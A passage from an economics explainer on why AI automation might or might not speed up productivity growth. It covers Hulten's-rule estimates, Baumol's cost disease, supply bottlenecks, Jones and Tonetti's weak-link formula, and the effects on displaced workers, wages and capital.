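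Acemoglu told MIT Economics that this may be one reason why US productivity has grown so slowly despite so many new technologies. But the estimate relies on the strong assumption that every kind of automation cuts costs by about 30%, a figure Acemoglu and Restrepo had only for industrial robots. If office software saved firms much more than that, automation added more to productivity than they calculate.

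### How much could AI add?

Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, used Hulten's rule to estimate that AI would raise US productivity by about 0.7% in total over ten years. Aghion and Bunel used the same formula with different inputs and got an estimate nearly ten times as large.

| | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the economy's tasks that AI could affect | 20% | 60% |
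| Share of those where using AI pays within ten years | 23% | 50% |
| Saving on labour costs | 27% | 40% |
| Labour's share of costs in those tasks | 57% | 57% |
| TFP gain after ten years | 0.7% | 6.8% |
| A year | 0.07 points | 0.68 points |

The largest disagreement is over how many tasks AI could affect. Acemoglu's 20% comes from a study of which tasks language models could speed up considerably, and Aghion and Bunel's 60% comes from a study of the abilities each job needs. Acemoglu's 23%, from research on computer vision, is the share of tasks where AI was worth its cost at the time. Aghion and Bunel object that this assumes AI gets no cheaper for a decade. They assume that computing costs fall by 22% a year, which makes AI worthwhile in about half the tasks. The 27% is the average gain in two experiments, one with customer service staff and one on professional writing, and Aghion and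 Bunel add a third, with programmers. Across all the plausible inputs, their estimates range from 0.07 to 1.24 points a year.

Most other estimates fall inside that range. *Aggregate Productivity Gains from Artificial Intelligence* (Filippucci, Gal and Schief, 2026) adds up projections for 65 US industries and estimates up to 0.9 points of TFP growth a year. The OECD paper *Miracle or Myth?* estimates 0.25 to 0.6 points. *AI as an Innovation*, by Jonathan Haskel of Imperial College London, starts from past investment in software and other intangible assets and estimates up to 1 point a year of extra labour productivity growth in the US and about 0.3 in Europe. The highest figures, 0.7 to 1.8 points, come from Anthropic, which used data on how people use its Claude models, according to the blog post *AI Economics* (2026). Anthropic sells those models, so it has an interest in the answer.

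US labour productivity grew 1.5% a year in the 2010s, and adding nearly any of these estimates to that rate would leave growth below 3%. But the savings in the formula come from experiments in which AI helped a person work faster, and an assistant that speeds up a worker by a quarter saves far less than software that does the whole task alone. The estimates therefore seem to support the view that AI can spread widely without a boom only where AI is a moderately useful tool, and they are weak evidence about AI that replaces people outright.

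*Contra Acemoglu on AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticises Acemoglu for counting only some of the ways AI could raise productivity. His estimate covers tasks that AI takes over or helps with, but leaves out later improvements in tasks that machines already do. If Jones and Tonetti are right, such improvements produced most of past TFP growth. But they take time to build up, so the omission matters more over thirty years than over ten.

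### New work for people

Machines could take over most of the tasks of 1950 without putting most people out of work because people found new things to do. The US Census Bureau keeps an index of job titles, which it updates as new ones come into use. *New Frontiers* (Autor, Chin and colleagues, 2024) used this index to identify the titles that appeared in each decade from 1940 to 2018, and linked them to census records and patents. It found that about 60% of American workers in 2018 had jobs whose titles did not exist in 1940. Inventions that extended what an occupation could produce led to more new titles in that occupation and more demand for its workers.

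A new job title is an imperfect sign of new work, since an old job can get a new name. In a 2021 draft, Autor, Salomons and Seegmiller found that the kind of new work also changed. Until about 1980, new titles appeared mostly in middle-paid production and clerical jobs. Since then, they have appeared mostly in well-paid professional jobs and, to a lesser extent, in low-paid services.

New work slows productivity growth only if people produce less in it than they did before, or if the new tasks exist mainly to keep the machines running. Jones and Tonetti give "repair the computer" and "enter data into a spreadsheet" as examples of tasks that did not always exist. They note that when tasks are complements, adding tasks like these can even reduce output, because somebody has to do each one before the product is finished.

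Industrial robots are a case where new work didn't arrive where the old work disappeared. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2020), in *Robots and Jobs*, compared local labour markets across the United States between 1990 and 2007. They measured how quickly 19 industries adopted robots in other countries, and combined this with where in the US those industries employed people (NBER, *Robots and Jobs in the US Labor Market*). Using foreign adoption helps separate the effect of robots from local problems that might have led American factories both to automate and to cut jobs. Areas that later became heavily exposed to robots had not been doing worse before 1990.

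One more robot per thousand workers lowered the share of people in work by 0.2 percentage points and wages by 0.42%. Each extra robot eliminated about six jobs in its area. According to MIT Sloan, robots eliminated about 400,000 jobs nationally, less than 0.3% of US employment. Robots therefore did lasting harm in particular places, but they automated too little of the country's work to raise measured productivity much, even with savings of around 30%.

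### AI that is cheap and spreads fast

If AI did a task for a tenth of what a person costs, and firms adopted it within a few years, neither slow adoption nor switching at equal cost would hold down productivity growth. A firm that replaced a $60 human contract review with a $6 software review would save $54 per review from the first day. Jones and Tonetti's result that switching adds nothing applies only when the cost of machines falls smoothly past the cost of people.

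The savings would also be large. By Hulten's rule, a 90% saving on a fifth of all work cuts total costs by about 11%. Over ten years, that adds a little more than 1 percentage point a year to TFP growth, about as much as average TFP growth since 1948. Once investment catches up, output per hour would grow about 2 percentage points a year faster than its 1.5% trend, which would be a boom. Lost rents would matter less, too. If a machine costs $8 an hour and replaces the worker who earned $81 and could earn $60 elsewhere, the firm saves $73 and the country gains $52, so lost rents offset less than a third of the firm's saving.

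New work could still keep people employed, but it would have to appear faster than it has in the past. If 60% of jobs had new titles after 78 years, new titles replaced old ones in roughly a ninth of all jobs per decade, whereas this AI would displace a fifth. People would also need an advantage over AI in the new tasks. Good new jobs would add to the boom, so new work would keep productivity growth slow only if most of it resembled the Uber driving in CitriniResearch's story.

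Any other explanation has to involve the work that AI doesn't do. As automated services become cheaper, households and firms may spend a growing share of their money on things that still need people, and slow productivity growth in those areas could hold back the average.

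## How does Baumol's cost disease slow a whole economy?

A string quartet still needs four musicians, and a piece takes as long to play as it did two hundred years ago. Musicians earn far more than they did then, because they would leave for other work if employers still paid the old wages. Silicon Continent's *Can AI solve Europe's problems?* makes the same point about hairdressers, who earn much more than in 1950 but are not dramatically more productive. Concerts and haircuts therefore become more expensive relative to cars and televisions, and they take up a growing share of spending if people keep buying them.

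### Baumol's two sectors

*Macroeconomics of Unbalanced Growth* (Baumol, 1967) builds a model of a whole economy on this observation. It divides economic activity into a progressive sector, where output per hour keeps rising, and a stagnant one, where it rises only occasionally. In the progressive sector, labour is a means to an end. Someone buying an air conditioner doesn't care how many hours of work went into it. In the stagnant sector, the labour is more or less the product. A half-hour horn quintet takes two and a half hours of work, and critics would object to any attempt to reduce that. Baumol accepted that the difference is one of degree. Jet aircraft, for example, raised the productivity of a professor who flew from New York to California to give a lecture.

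In the model, labour is the only cost and stagnant productivity doesn't grow at all:

stagnant output = a × L₁

progressive output = b × L₂ × e^(rt)

Here L₁ and L₂ are the workers in each sector, a and b are constants, and e^(rt) is compound growth at rate r for t years. Both sectors pay the same wage, since workers would otherwise leave the one that paid less. The wage rises in line with progressive productivity, so it equals W × e^(rt), where W is the starting wage. Dividing the wage by output per worker gives the cost of one unit:

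cost of a stagnant unit = W × e^(rt) ÷ a

cost of a progressive unit = W ÷ b

The cost of an air conditioner stays the same, while the cost of a concert rises at rate r forever. If r is 2% a year, concerts double in price relative to air conditioners every 35 years. Slower wage growth would lower both costs but leave their ratio unchanged.

The outcome depends on how buyers respond. If they keep spending the same share of their money on each product (σ = 1), they buy fewer and fewer concerts for each air conditioner. Baumol thought that handmade furniture, fine pottery and the running of stately homes had declined in this way and survived only as luxuries, if at all. But customers kept paying for shops and universities as their costs rose, and governments can keep a service going with subsidies.

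Suppose, then, that people insist on the two products in fixed proportions. Each progressive worker makes e^(rt) times as much as at the start, so the stagnant sector needs e^(rt) times as many workers for each progressive worker to keep up. If K is the starting ratio of stagnant to progressive workers and L is the whole workforce, which stays the same size, then

L₁ = L × K × e^(rt) ÷ (1 + K × e^(rt))

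Both outputs now grow at the same rate, which is therefore also the growth rate of the economy. The stagnant sector can grow only by adding workers, so the economy grows exactly as fast as L₁ does:

growth = r ÷ (1 + K × e^(rt))

With r at 2% and half the workers in each sector, the economy grows by 1% a year at first. After 35 years, two-thirds of the workers are in the stagnant sector and growth is 0.67%. After a century, 88% are in that sector and growth is 0.24%. Growth keeps falling towards zero because productivity in the stagnant sector doesn't grow. If it grew slowly, the economy's growth would fall towards that slow rate instead.

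### Growth as a weighted average

Fixed proportions are an extreme case, and economists now use a more general formula:

aggregate productivity growth = the sum, over all sectors, of share of spending × productivity growth

If a sector receives 10% of all spending, 1% more of its output is worth 0.1% of the total. A sector with a small share of spending can therefore improve very quickly and hardly affect average productivity growth. An industry with 2% of spending and productivity growth of 12% a year adds only about a quarter of a percentage point to the average.

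The shares also change. When one sector's productivity grows faster than another's, its relative price falls by the difference. For each 1% fall in price, buyers take σ% more, so the ratio of spending on the two changes as follows:

growth of (fast share ÷ slow share) = −(1 − σ) × (fast productivity growth − slow productivity growth)

If two sectors each receive half of all spending, and productivity grows by 10% a year in one and 0.5% in the other, aggregate productivity grows by 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0.5, or 5.25%. If σ is 0.3, the ratio of spending in the fast-growing sector to spending in the slow-growing one shrinks by 0.7 × 9.5, or 6.65% a year (compounded continuously).

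| Years from the start | Fast sector's share of spending | Growth in output per hour, % a year | Output per hour, start = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 5.25 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 34% | 3.7 | 1.6 |
| 20 | 21% | 2.5 | 2.1 |
| 33 | 10% | 1.45 | 2.7 |
| 50 | 3% | 0.8 | 3.3 |

The disease does eventually slow growth as Baumol predicted, but it takes decades. Output per hour grows by about 4.5% a year over the first ten years, and growth stays above 3% for about fifteen years. Meanwhile, the economy automates on a large scale. After a decade, the fast sector could make its original output with 37% of its original workers. If machines account for the whole gain, they have taken over nearly a third of the work people did across the economy at the start.

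So cost disease alone does not produce both large-scale automation and slow growth within a decade. In this example, growth is below 2.2% from the first year only if the fast sector starts with less than 18% of spending. Machines would then take over only about 11% of the original work in ten years, about half of what counts as large-scale.

Long-run growth depends on σ. If σ is 1, spending shares never change and growth stays at 5.25%. If σ is 2, spending shifts towards the fast sector. After 23 years that sector has 90% of spending, and growth has risen to about 9%.

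### How large has the drag been?

Nordhaus (2008), in *Baumol's Diseases*, tested Baumol's predictions on US industries between 1948 and 2001. Industries with slow productivity growth had rising relative prices and falling relative output. Buyers did cut back somewhat, so Baumol's assumption of fixed proportions was too strict. But they didn't cut back enough to stop the slow industries' share of spending from rising. That rising share reduced overall productivity growth, an effect Nordhaus called the "growth disease".

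Duernecker, Herrendorf and Valentinyi (2022), in *Structural Change within the Services Sector and the Future of Cost Disease*, extended the test to 2019 with better data on workers' skills. They used the TFP growth of 63 US industries to recalculate the national average as if each industry had kept the share of the economy it had around 1950. The difference between this average and the actual one is the drag from the changing mix of industries.

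| TFP growth, % a year | 1949–59 | 1959–69 | 1969–79 | 1979–89 | 1989–99 | 1999–2009 | 2009–19 | Whole period |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual | 1.00 | 1.10 | 0.35 | 0.28 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| With the industry mix of 1950 | 1.08 | 1.30 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.84 | 0.51 | 0.61 | 0.81 |
| Drag | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.17 | 0.48 | 0.34 | 0.26 | 0.13 | 0.24 |

The dataset gives lower TFP growth than the Bureau of Labor Statistics does, but its estimate of the drag is similar to earlier ones, including Nordhaus's. Without the accumulated drag, TFP would have been 18% higher in 2019. The drag on labour productivity was 0.16 percentage points a year.

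Duernecker and his colleagues call the changing industry mix a major contributor to the productivity slowdown of the 1970s and 1980s, but their table supports this only for the 1980s. TFP growth fell by three-quarters of a percentage point between the 1960s and the 1970s, and it would have fallen by as much if the industry mix had stayed as it was in 1950. Most of the slowdown happened within industries. The drag from the changing mix also shrank from the 1990s onwards, so it can't explain why productivity growth was weak in the 2010s.

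Duernecker and his colleagues expect the drag on growth to stay small. In the past, it came mainly from people spending a smaller share of their income on goods. Goods now make up only a fifth of the US economy, so this shift has little further to go. From now on, the drag depends on how people divide their spending among services. Using data on household spending, Duernecker and his colleagues estimate that services with fast and slow productivity growth are substitutes, with σ above 1. If so, people switch to other services as stagnant ones become more expensive, and the stagnant ones never come to dominate the economy. The estimate is based on past price changes, which were much smaller than the ones AI might cause.

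The drag may persist in Europe. *Structural Change and Productivity Growth in Europe* (Duernecker and Sanchez-Martinez, 2021) estimates that the changing mix of sectors reduced labour productivity growth in 14 EU countries by about 0.4 points a year after 1970, when actual growth averaged 2%. The reduction ranged from about 0.1 points in Portugal and Sweden to 0.8 in Spain. The paper projects a drag of about 0.35 points a year over the following decade, because productivity grows by only 0.6% a year in European services, against 2.4% in industry, and the most stagnant services are still expanding. A model by Sen (2020), which divides services into two groups instead of nine, predicts that the drag in Europe will fade. The forecast therefore depends partly on how finely economists divide the service sector.

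Silicon Continent applies the same reasoning to AI. Tourism brings in between a tenth and a fifth of GDP in Spain, Italy and Greece, and AI can handle the bookings but not the hospitality. It concludes that Europe will gain less from AI than other regions, which follows from the weighted average if AI does little for sectors like tourism.

### When uneven progress slows the fast sectors too

In Baumol's model, the progressive sector keeps improving at its own pace whatever happens elsewhere. Acemoglu, Autor and Patterson (2024) suggest in *Bottlenecks* that a slow sector can hold back innovation in the fast ones. A better car needs better software and sensors, but also better batteries, tyres and drivetrains. The first commercially successful hybrid car, the Toyota Prius of 1997, still ran mainly on a petrol engine because its battery was too weak. Lithium-ion batteries later allowed fully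 electric cars to be mass-produced and led to battery-powered drones.

To test the idea, they looked at 462 US manufacturing industries between 1977 and 2007. For each industry, they measured how fast its suppliers' TFP had grown on average and how much that growth varied from one supplier to another. Among industries whose suppliers had the same average TFP growth, those with more uneven growth across suppliers tended to improve more slowly. Doubling the variance of supplier growth was associated with TFP growth about 0.9 percentage points lower.

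Progress also became more uneven after the mid-1970s, as the variance of TFP growth across manufacturing industries tripled, largely because of computers and electronics. Acemoglu and colleagues calculate that if the variance had stayed at its 1977 to 1987 level, manufacturing productivity would have grown twice as fast in the decade to 2007. In another calculation, they slowed the ten fastest-growing industries slightly and sped up the slower half of all industries to keep the average the same, which added 0.6 percentage points to manufacturing TFP growth. Pharmaceuticals, basic chemicals and turbine generators were among the industries that held others back most, while surgical instruments and industrial valves were among those held back most.

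An industry and its suppliers might slow down together for some unrelated reason, such as a recession. To reduce the influence of such factors, Acemoglu and colleagues repeated the analysis using only the part of supplier growth that also appeared in France, Germany and Britain, and got similar results. Industries whose suppliers later progressed unevenly had not already been growing more slowly, which also supports their finding. They still call the size of the effect "suggestive but far from definitive".

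Fernald and Piga (2023), in their *Comment on "Bottlenecks"*, are more sceptical. The manufacturing dataset behind the result looks very different from others and doesn't show the well-known slowdowns of the early 1970s and mid-2000s or the speed-up between them. When they repeated the analysis with better data, which divide the economy into fewer industries, uneven innovation was, if anything, good for growth. They call the effect "an intriguing conjecture" rather than a proven fact. Because the result changes sign with the dataset, it is weak support for any forecast about AI. If the mechanism were real, though, it would matter a great deal, because AI is improving some inputs much faster than others. Growth would then fall short of the weighted average from the first year, and a breakthrough in a lagging input could release a lot of growth at once.

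### Slow services that other firms buy

Baumol's result assumes that people buy the stagnant product themselves. Oulton (1999), in *Must the growth rate decline?*, pointed out that many growing services sell mainly to other firms. He compared an economy that makes cars and haircuts with one that makes cars and business services, such as accounting, which carmakers buy. In the haircut economy, workers move into hairdressing and growth falls, as in Baumol's model. In the other economy, only cars reach the consumer, and

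growth in cars per worker = TFP growth in carmaking + business services' share of carmakers' costs × productivity growth in business services

If TFP grows by 3% a year in carmaking and 1% in the business services carmakers buy, output grows by 3.2% a year when services are a fifth of carmakers' costs and by 3.5% when they are half. Growth is higher in the second case, even though half the workforce is then in the slower industry, because the car industry keeps all of its own TFP growth when it buys more services and also benefits from improvements in them. Baumol told an interviewer that Oulton was "absolutely right".

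Oulton's result holds only if the service's productivity grows at least a little. Hartwig and Krämer (2017), in *The Growth Disease at 50*, checked this for the G7 countries except Canada. Services sold to firms grew as a share of the economy, but official TFP in the category that covers most business services fell in all six countries. The changing mix of industries also reduced TFP growth in all six, for example by 0.04 points in Germany between 1991 and 2007, 0.46 in the US between 1977 and 2007, and 0.58 in Britain between 1970 and 2007. These figures compare the end of each period with its beginning, so they are larger than a yearly average would be.

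The result also depends on what the service replaces. In Oulton's example, carmakers buy services instead of employing more people themselves. Suppose instead that a carmaker needs to buy both design software, which gets 10% better each year, and legal approval, which gets 0.5% better. As the software gets cheaper, the carmaker's spending shifts towards lawyers in the same way as household spending shifts in the two-sector example, and growth slows just as much. Many of the tasks that AI leaves to people, such as checking and signing off its work, may be like legal approval in this example.

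### Are slow services really that slow?

Statisticians calculate the real output of a service by dividing its revenue by a price index. If an accountant's fee rises by 5% and the advice is 2% better, the index should rise by only about 3%. But the quality of advice is hard to judge, and if the index rises by the full 5%, real output doesn't include the improvement. According to a count by Timmer and colleagues (2010), which Hartwig and Krämer cite, 48% of European statistical offices used unsuitable price indices for business services around the year 2000.

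Oulton doubts that productivity in business services fell, because that would mean firms had forgotten what they knew. His figures for Britain, from an older source, show TFP in financial and business services rising by about 1% a year between 1973 and 1995. The newer data that Hartwig and Krämer used show it falling by 1.3% a year. The move into services slightly raised British TFP growth according to the older figures, but lowered it according to the newer ones.

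Hartwig and Krämer reply that productivity could fall for other reasons, such as weak competition among many small firms. They also corrected the figures by replacing falling TFP in finance and business services with zero growth, but the drag disappeared only in Germany. When they assumed that business services improved as fast as the average for the market economy, it disappeared in France, Germany and Japan but not in Italy, Britain or the US. Better figures for services couldn't remove the whole effect because in most of these countries manufacturing and farming, which had good productivity growth, were shrinking as a share of the economy.

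Mismeasurement would also have to get worse over time to explain a slowdown. Suppose official figures always understate growth in slow services by one percentage point a year. If these services grow from 50% to 70% of spending, the understatement of overall growth rises from 0.5 to 0.7 points, which accounts for only 0.2 points of the measured slowdown. AI could make the error much larger if it mostly improves the quality of advice, teaching or entertainment. The forecast of mass automation with ordinary growth might then hold in the official figures while living standards rose much faster.

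### Slower growth and rising living standards

People can keep getting richer and benefiting from progress in the fast sector even as the growth rate falls. In the two-sector example, growth has dropped to 1.45% after 33 years. By then, the fast sector makes 5.4 times as much as at the start with a fifth of its original workers. The slow sector makes 2.1 times as much, mostly because it has 80% more workers. An hour's pay buys 27 times as much of the fast product as at the start and 18% more of the slow one.

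The fast sector stops adding much to growth because its product has become so cheap that people spend little on it and gain little from having more. The gains already made remain, but they are uneven. Over 33 years, someone who spends nearly everything on the slow product has become only about 18% better off, while the average person has 2.7 times as much to live on.

The boundary between the sectors can also move. Baumol noted that the mass media had created close substitutes for live performance and achieved spectacular gains in productivity. A quartet still needs four players, but a recording lets any number of people hear them. As a stagnant service gets more expensive, inventors have more to gain from finding a substitute, and a close substitute raises σ and weakens the disease. Inventors can do less where customers are paying for a person's presence, as many concertgoers still are.

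## How much can total output rise if AI does a third of the work?

In the two-sector example, the fast sector's product became so cheap after a few decades that having more of it added almost nothing to growth. Jones and Tonetti consider the extreme case, in which AI becomes infinitely productive at some of the economy's tasks, so that the output of those tasks is unlimited and free, while everything else stays the same. Total output still rises by only a limited amount, because people and older machines have to do the remaining tasks as before.

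The idea comes from a theory that the economist Michael Kremer published in 1993. He named it after the O-rings, the rubber seals whose failure in cold weather destroyed the space shuttle Challenger, as the economics blog Conversable Economist (2026) recounts. The quality of the other parts could not make up for one bad seal. In Jones's office example, computers invert matrices very quickly, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert.

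### The weak-link formula

Suppose AI takes over tasks that make up a third of all costs in the economy, and its output at those tasks grows to x times the starting level. Everything else stays the same, and total output starts at 1. If σ is 0.5, total output becomes

output = 1 ÷ (2/3 + 1/3 ÷ x)

Output is 1.2 when x is 2 and 1.43 when x is 10. It never passes 1.5, however large x gets, because the 2/3 for the remaining tasks doesn't shrink.

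For any σ below 1 and any share of costs s, the formula is

output = [(1 − s) + s × x^(−p)]^(−1/p), where p = (1 − σ) ÷ σ

As x grows without limit, x^(−p) shrinks to zero, which leaves Jones and Tonetti's result:

output = (1 ÷ (1 − s))^(σ ÷ (1 − σ))

The result uses the tasks' share of costs, which official statistics can supply. Earlier work on automation and growth expressed the same limit in terms of the fraction of tasks that machines do, which is much harder to observe.

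Jones and Tonetti first apply the formula to software, which they put at about 2% of US GDP. Unlimited free software would raise GDP by 2% if σ is 0.5 and by 0.9% if σ is 0.3, their preferred value. They base the 2% share on the size of the publishing industry, which includes software companies. Banks and carmakers also write software for their own use, so the true share is probably higher, but even with a 4% share, GDP would rise by only 1.8% if σ is 0.3.

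Jones and Tonetti then consider cognitive work, meaning anything a remote worker could do with a computer. They assume AI takes over work that earns half of all labor income. Workers receive about two-thirds of GDP, so this work accounts for about a third of GDP. GDP becomes 1.19 times as large if σ is 0.3, 1.5 times if it is 0.5 and 3.4 times if it is 0.75.

The table shows how much GDP rises for different values of σ. The last three columns are for AI doing a third of the economy's work, measured by cost.

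| σ | Software free and unlimited | AI's output at its tasks doubles | AI's output rises tenfold | AI's output is unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.5% | 10% | 11% | 11% |
| 0.3 | 0.9% | 14% | 19% | 19% |
| 0.5 | 2.0% | 20% | 43% | 50% |
| 0.75 | 6% | 24% | 80% | 238% |
| 1 | no limit | 26% | 115% | no limit |
| 1.5 | no limit | 28% | 166% | no limit |

For a doubling, σ matters fairly little because the gain is between 14% and 28% for every σ from 0.3 to 1.5. For a tenfold increase, the gain ranges from 19% to 166%. Two people could therefore agree that AI will do a third of the work for almost nothing, yet one could expect GDP to rise by a fifth and the other expect it to more than triple.

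With σ at 0.3, doubling AI's output raises total output by 14 of the possible 19 percentage points, so further improvements at the same tasks can add at most 5. Growth then depends on AI taking on more tasks.

### Why Hulten's rule breaks down

Acemoglu estimated AI's effect with Hulten's rule, as did Aghion and Bunel. The σ = 1 row in the table shows what the rule gives when applied to continuously compounded percentage changes. The rule is exact in that case because spending shares don't change. When tasks are complements, the improving tasks take a smaller share of total spending as they get cheaper, so each further improvement raises total output by less.

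Baqaee and Farhi (2019), in *The Macroeconomic Impact of Microeconomic Shocks*, worked out the correction for a whole economy of industries that buy from each other. They point out that losing much of the electricity supply would do far more damage than a large failure at Walmart, because shoppers can go to another store but factories still need power. Hulten's rule treats the two losses as equal, since Walmart and electricity production each have sales of about 4% of US GDP. When industries are complements, the rule understates the damage from bad shocks and overstates the benefit from good ones.

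The oil shocks of the 1970s show how much this can matter. Hulten's rule implies that they reduced world output by 0.23%. Baqaee and Farhi estimate a reduction of 0.61% after allowing for the rise in oil's share of spending as it became scarce. They also calculate that Baumol's disease, the shift of spending towards industries with slow productivity growth, took 20 percentage points off total US TFP growth between 1948 and 2014. Duernecker and his colleagues found a similar figure, 18%, with different data.

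Hulten's rule is accurate enough for moderate improvements. In an example from Korinek and colleagues, AI does 12% of the work that people did before and cuts the cost of that work by about 36%. The rule gives a TFP gain of 3.2%, compared with 2.9% in their exact solution. Acemoglu's estimate and Aghion and Bunel's involve savings of roughly this size, so the correction would change them little. The correction becomes important when AI makes a large part of the economy's work nearly free.

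### What is σ?

Jones and Tonetti infer an upper limit on σ across tasks from the elasticity between capital and labour, which economists have estimated many times. The two elasticities would be equal if firms could never move a task from a person to a machine. Because firms can do this, capital and labour replace each other more easily than tasks do, so σ must be lower than the elasticity between capital and labour. For that elasticity, Jones and Tonetti cite a mean of 0.3 from a review of earlier estimates by Gechert and colleagues, 0.5 to 0.7 from Oberfield and Raval, and 0.4 to 0.5 from Young.

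This gives an upper bound on σ but no lower bound. If the true elasticity between capital and labour is 0.3, σ is below 0.3, and the gain from automating a third of the economy is less than 19%. If it is 0.8, the value Acemoglu and Restrepo use, σ could be anything up to 0.8, and most of the gains in the table are possible. Bayesian Investor's *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a blog post written after a talk by Jones, puts σ in the model at 0.2, which would reduce the gain to 11%.

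Jones and Tonetti's other evidence is the history of computers. A chip now holds about 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s. If computing were a good substitute for other inputs, firms would have spent a growing share of their money on it as it got cheaper. The share of US business income that went to the owners of computers rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% in the late 1990s, but it has since fallen to 3.0%. Computers spread to many more tasks in those years, which should have pushed the share up, so the fall suggests that σ is well below 1. This evidence is also the closest to the case of AI because the price changed so much. However, the figures come from a December 2024 release and miss most of the recent spending on AI data centres.

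Estimates of σ for occupations are higher. Korinek and colleagues use 0.5, which goes back to Humlum's estimate across three broad groups of occupations. They note that other occupation-based estimates, such as one by Burstein, Morales and Vogel, are above 1. If σ is above 1, there is no weak link and the gains have no ceiling.

One reason for the gap may be that the two kinds of estimate measure different things. A task is a step in making something, and a hospital still needs anaesthesia however cheap surgery becomes. Different occupations, however, may make competing products. If AI made illustrators' work nearly free, publishers could buy more illustrations and fewer photographs, and illustrators and photographers would look like substitutes even though each publisher still needs both pictures and text. Baqaee and Farhi describe a similar pattern among producers, where industries tend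 to be complements while firms in the same industry tend to be substitutes.

Which figure applies to AI depends on how it spreads. If AI takes over some of the steps in nearly every product, the lower estimates for tasks are the better guide. If it takes over whole products, such as tax advice or translation, buyers can shift their spending towards them, and the estimates for occupations become more relevant. The first case seems closer to cognitive jobs, since most jobs mix work that AI could do alone with work that it couldn't.

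Firms also need time to substitute one input for another. Baqaee and Farhi cite several estimates close to zero for the elasticity of substitution between a firm's different supplies, but these measure responses within a business cycle. Over ten or forty years, firms can redesign their products to use less of the scarce input. A σ of 0.3 may therefore be about right for a fast transition and too low for a slow one.

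Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, stress that the case for bottlenecks depends heavily on a small σ, and that output could make massive one-off gains even if AI never takes over large pockets of work. The formula supports them when AI does nearly everything. If AI eliminated the cost of tasks that make up 95% of total costs, output would rise to 3.6 times its starting level with σ at 0.3, and to 20 times with σ at 0.5. Spread over twenty years, the smaller gain is 6.6% a year.

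### What happens to the people AI replaces?

Jones and Tonetti's 19% figure is for GDP. Output per hour also depends on what happens to the displaced workers, who make up half the workforce in this example. Jones and Tonetti's formula holds the other tasks fixed, so it in effect assumes that the displaced workers do nothing.

Suppose 100 people work in the economy, all for the same pay. AI takes over the work of 50 of them and does it for free. The economy now needs the tasks of the other 50, which made up a third of GDP, and the tasks that machines already did, which made up another third. With σ at 0.3, the general formula becomes

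output = [1/3 × (machine tasks)^(−7/3) + 1/3 × (human tasks)^(−7/3)]^(−3/7)

where both kinds of task start at 1. The free AI tasks have dropped out.

If the 50 displaced people stay idle, both terms are unchanged and output is (2/3)^(−3/7), or 1.19 times what it was. But half as many people are working, so output per hour is 1.19 ÷ 0.5, or 2.38 times what it was.

If the 50 all move to the remaining human tasks, those tasks have twice as many workers and produce twice as much, and total output rises to 1.48. Hours worked are the same as before, so output per hour also rises by 48%. The gain is much less than a doubling because the machines at the other tasks have not changed and now hold back total output.

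If the country also doubles its machines and buildings, both terms double and output is twice 1.19, or 2.38.

| What the displaced half do | GDP | Output per hour | GDP growth a year, over 10 years | Output per hour, over 10 years | GDP growth a year, over 40 years | Output per hour, over 40 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay idle | +19% | +138% | 1.8% | 9.1% | 0.4% | 2.2% |
| Move to the remaining human tasks, same capital | +48% | +48% | 4.0% | 4.0% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
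| Move to the remaining human tasks, capital doubles | +138% | +138% | 9.1% | 9.1% | 2.2% | 2.2% |

These rates include only the gain from AI taking over half of labour's tasks. Other progress would add to them, but by less than the usual trend, because that trend includes gains from past automation.

Bottlenecks can therefore keep the rise in GDP small, but fast displacement still produces fast growth in output per hour. Over ten years, output per hour grows by at least 4% a year in every row, well above the 3% that counts as rapid. Over forty years, the same automation adds between 1.0% and 2.2% a year, which is hard to tell apart from ordinary growth. Conversable Economist expects the changes to take a few decades, and on that timetable Jones's forecast of modest growth is consistent with AI eventually doing a third of the economy's work. But if AI did a third of the work by the mid-2030s,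 output per hour would grow faster than its usual pace, at least with σ at 0.3.

The equal-pay assumption makes the figures in the first row somewhat too high. Cognitive workers earn more than average, so AI could take over work that accounts for half of all pay while displacing fewer than half of all hours. If it displaced 40% of hours and those workers stayed idle, output per hour would rise by 98%, or 7.1% a year over ten years.

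### Wages and capital

If the displaced workers crowd into the remaining tasks and capital stays the same, the average real wage falls by 63% and the labour share falls from 67% to 17%, even though GDP rises by nearly half. The owners of machines and buildings receive 3.7 times as much for each one as before.

This situation would be hard to sustain. Investors would build more machines to earn such high returns, and firms would give some machine tasks back to people because wages were so low. Jones and Tonetti rule out the second response for simplicity, but both would push the output gain above the 48% in the table. If some people refused to work for a third of their old pay, output per hour would rise further, because fewer people would be sharing the same machines.

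If the capital stock also doubles, labour receives half of all income and GDP is 2.38 times as large, so the average wage rises by 78%. In this example, with the same AI but no extra capital, wages fall by almost two-thirds.

But doubling the capital stock in ten years would be a huge effort. Korinek and colleagues put US capital at about 3.5 times annual GDP, so the extra machines and buildings would cost about 3.5 times the starting GDP. Even with GDP more than doubling over the decade, this would take a little over a fifth of GDP each year on top of normal investment. Capital also includes some land, and AI can't make more of it, as Conversable Economist points out. So over ten years, growth in output per hour would probably fall between the 4.0% and 9.1% in the table. Forty years would be ample time for the investment.

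Improvements in the remaining tasks would add more. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, objects that Jones and Tonetti assign each task to either a person or a machine, when AI often helps a person do a task that it can't do alone. He also expects firms to aim their research at the bottlenecks, where improvements are worth the most. In Jones and Tonetti's model, new ideas improve machines at every task. If AI made people 25% faster at the tasks they keep, GDP would rise by 31% instead of 19%, even with the displaced half idle. Coey acknowledges that he hasn't offered a model.

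### When displacement and slow growth could still go together

A very low σ changes the ten-year result for the case where displaced workers find new work. Suppose σ is 0.1, everyone displaced moves to the remaining human tasks, and capital doesn't grow. Output per hour rises by only 13%, or 1.2% a year over ten years. With σ at 0.2, it rises by 30%, or 2.6% a year. Productivity growth would look ordinary even though AI had taken over half of all human work within a decade.

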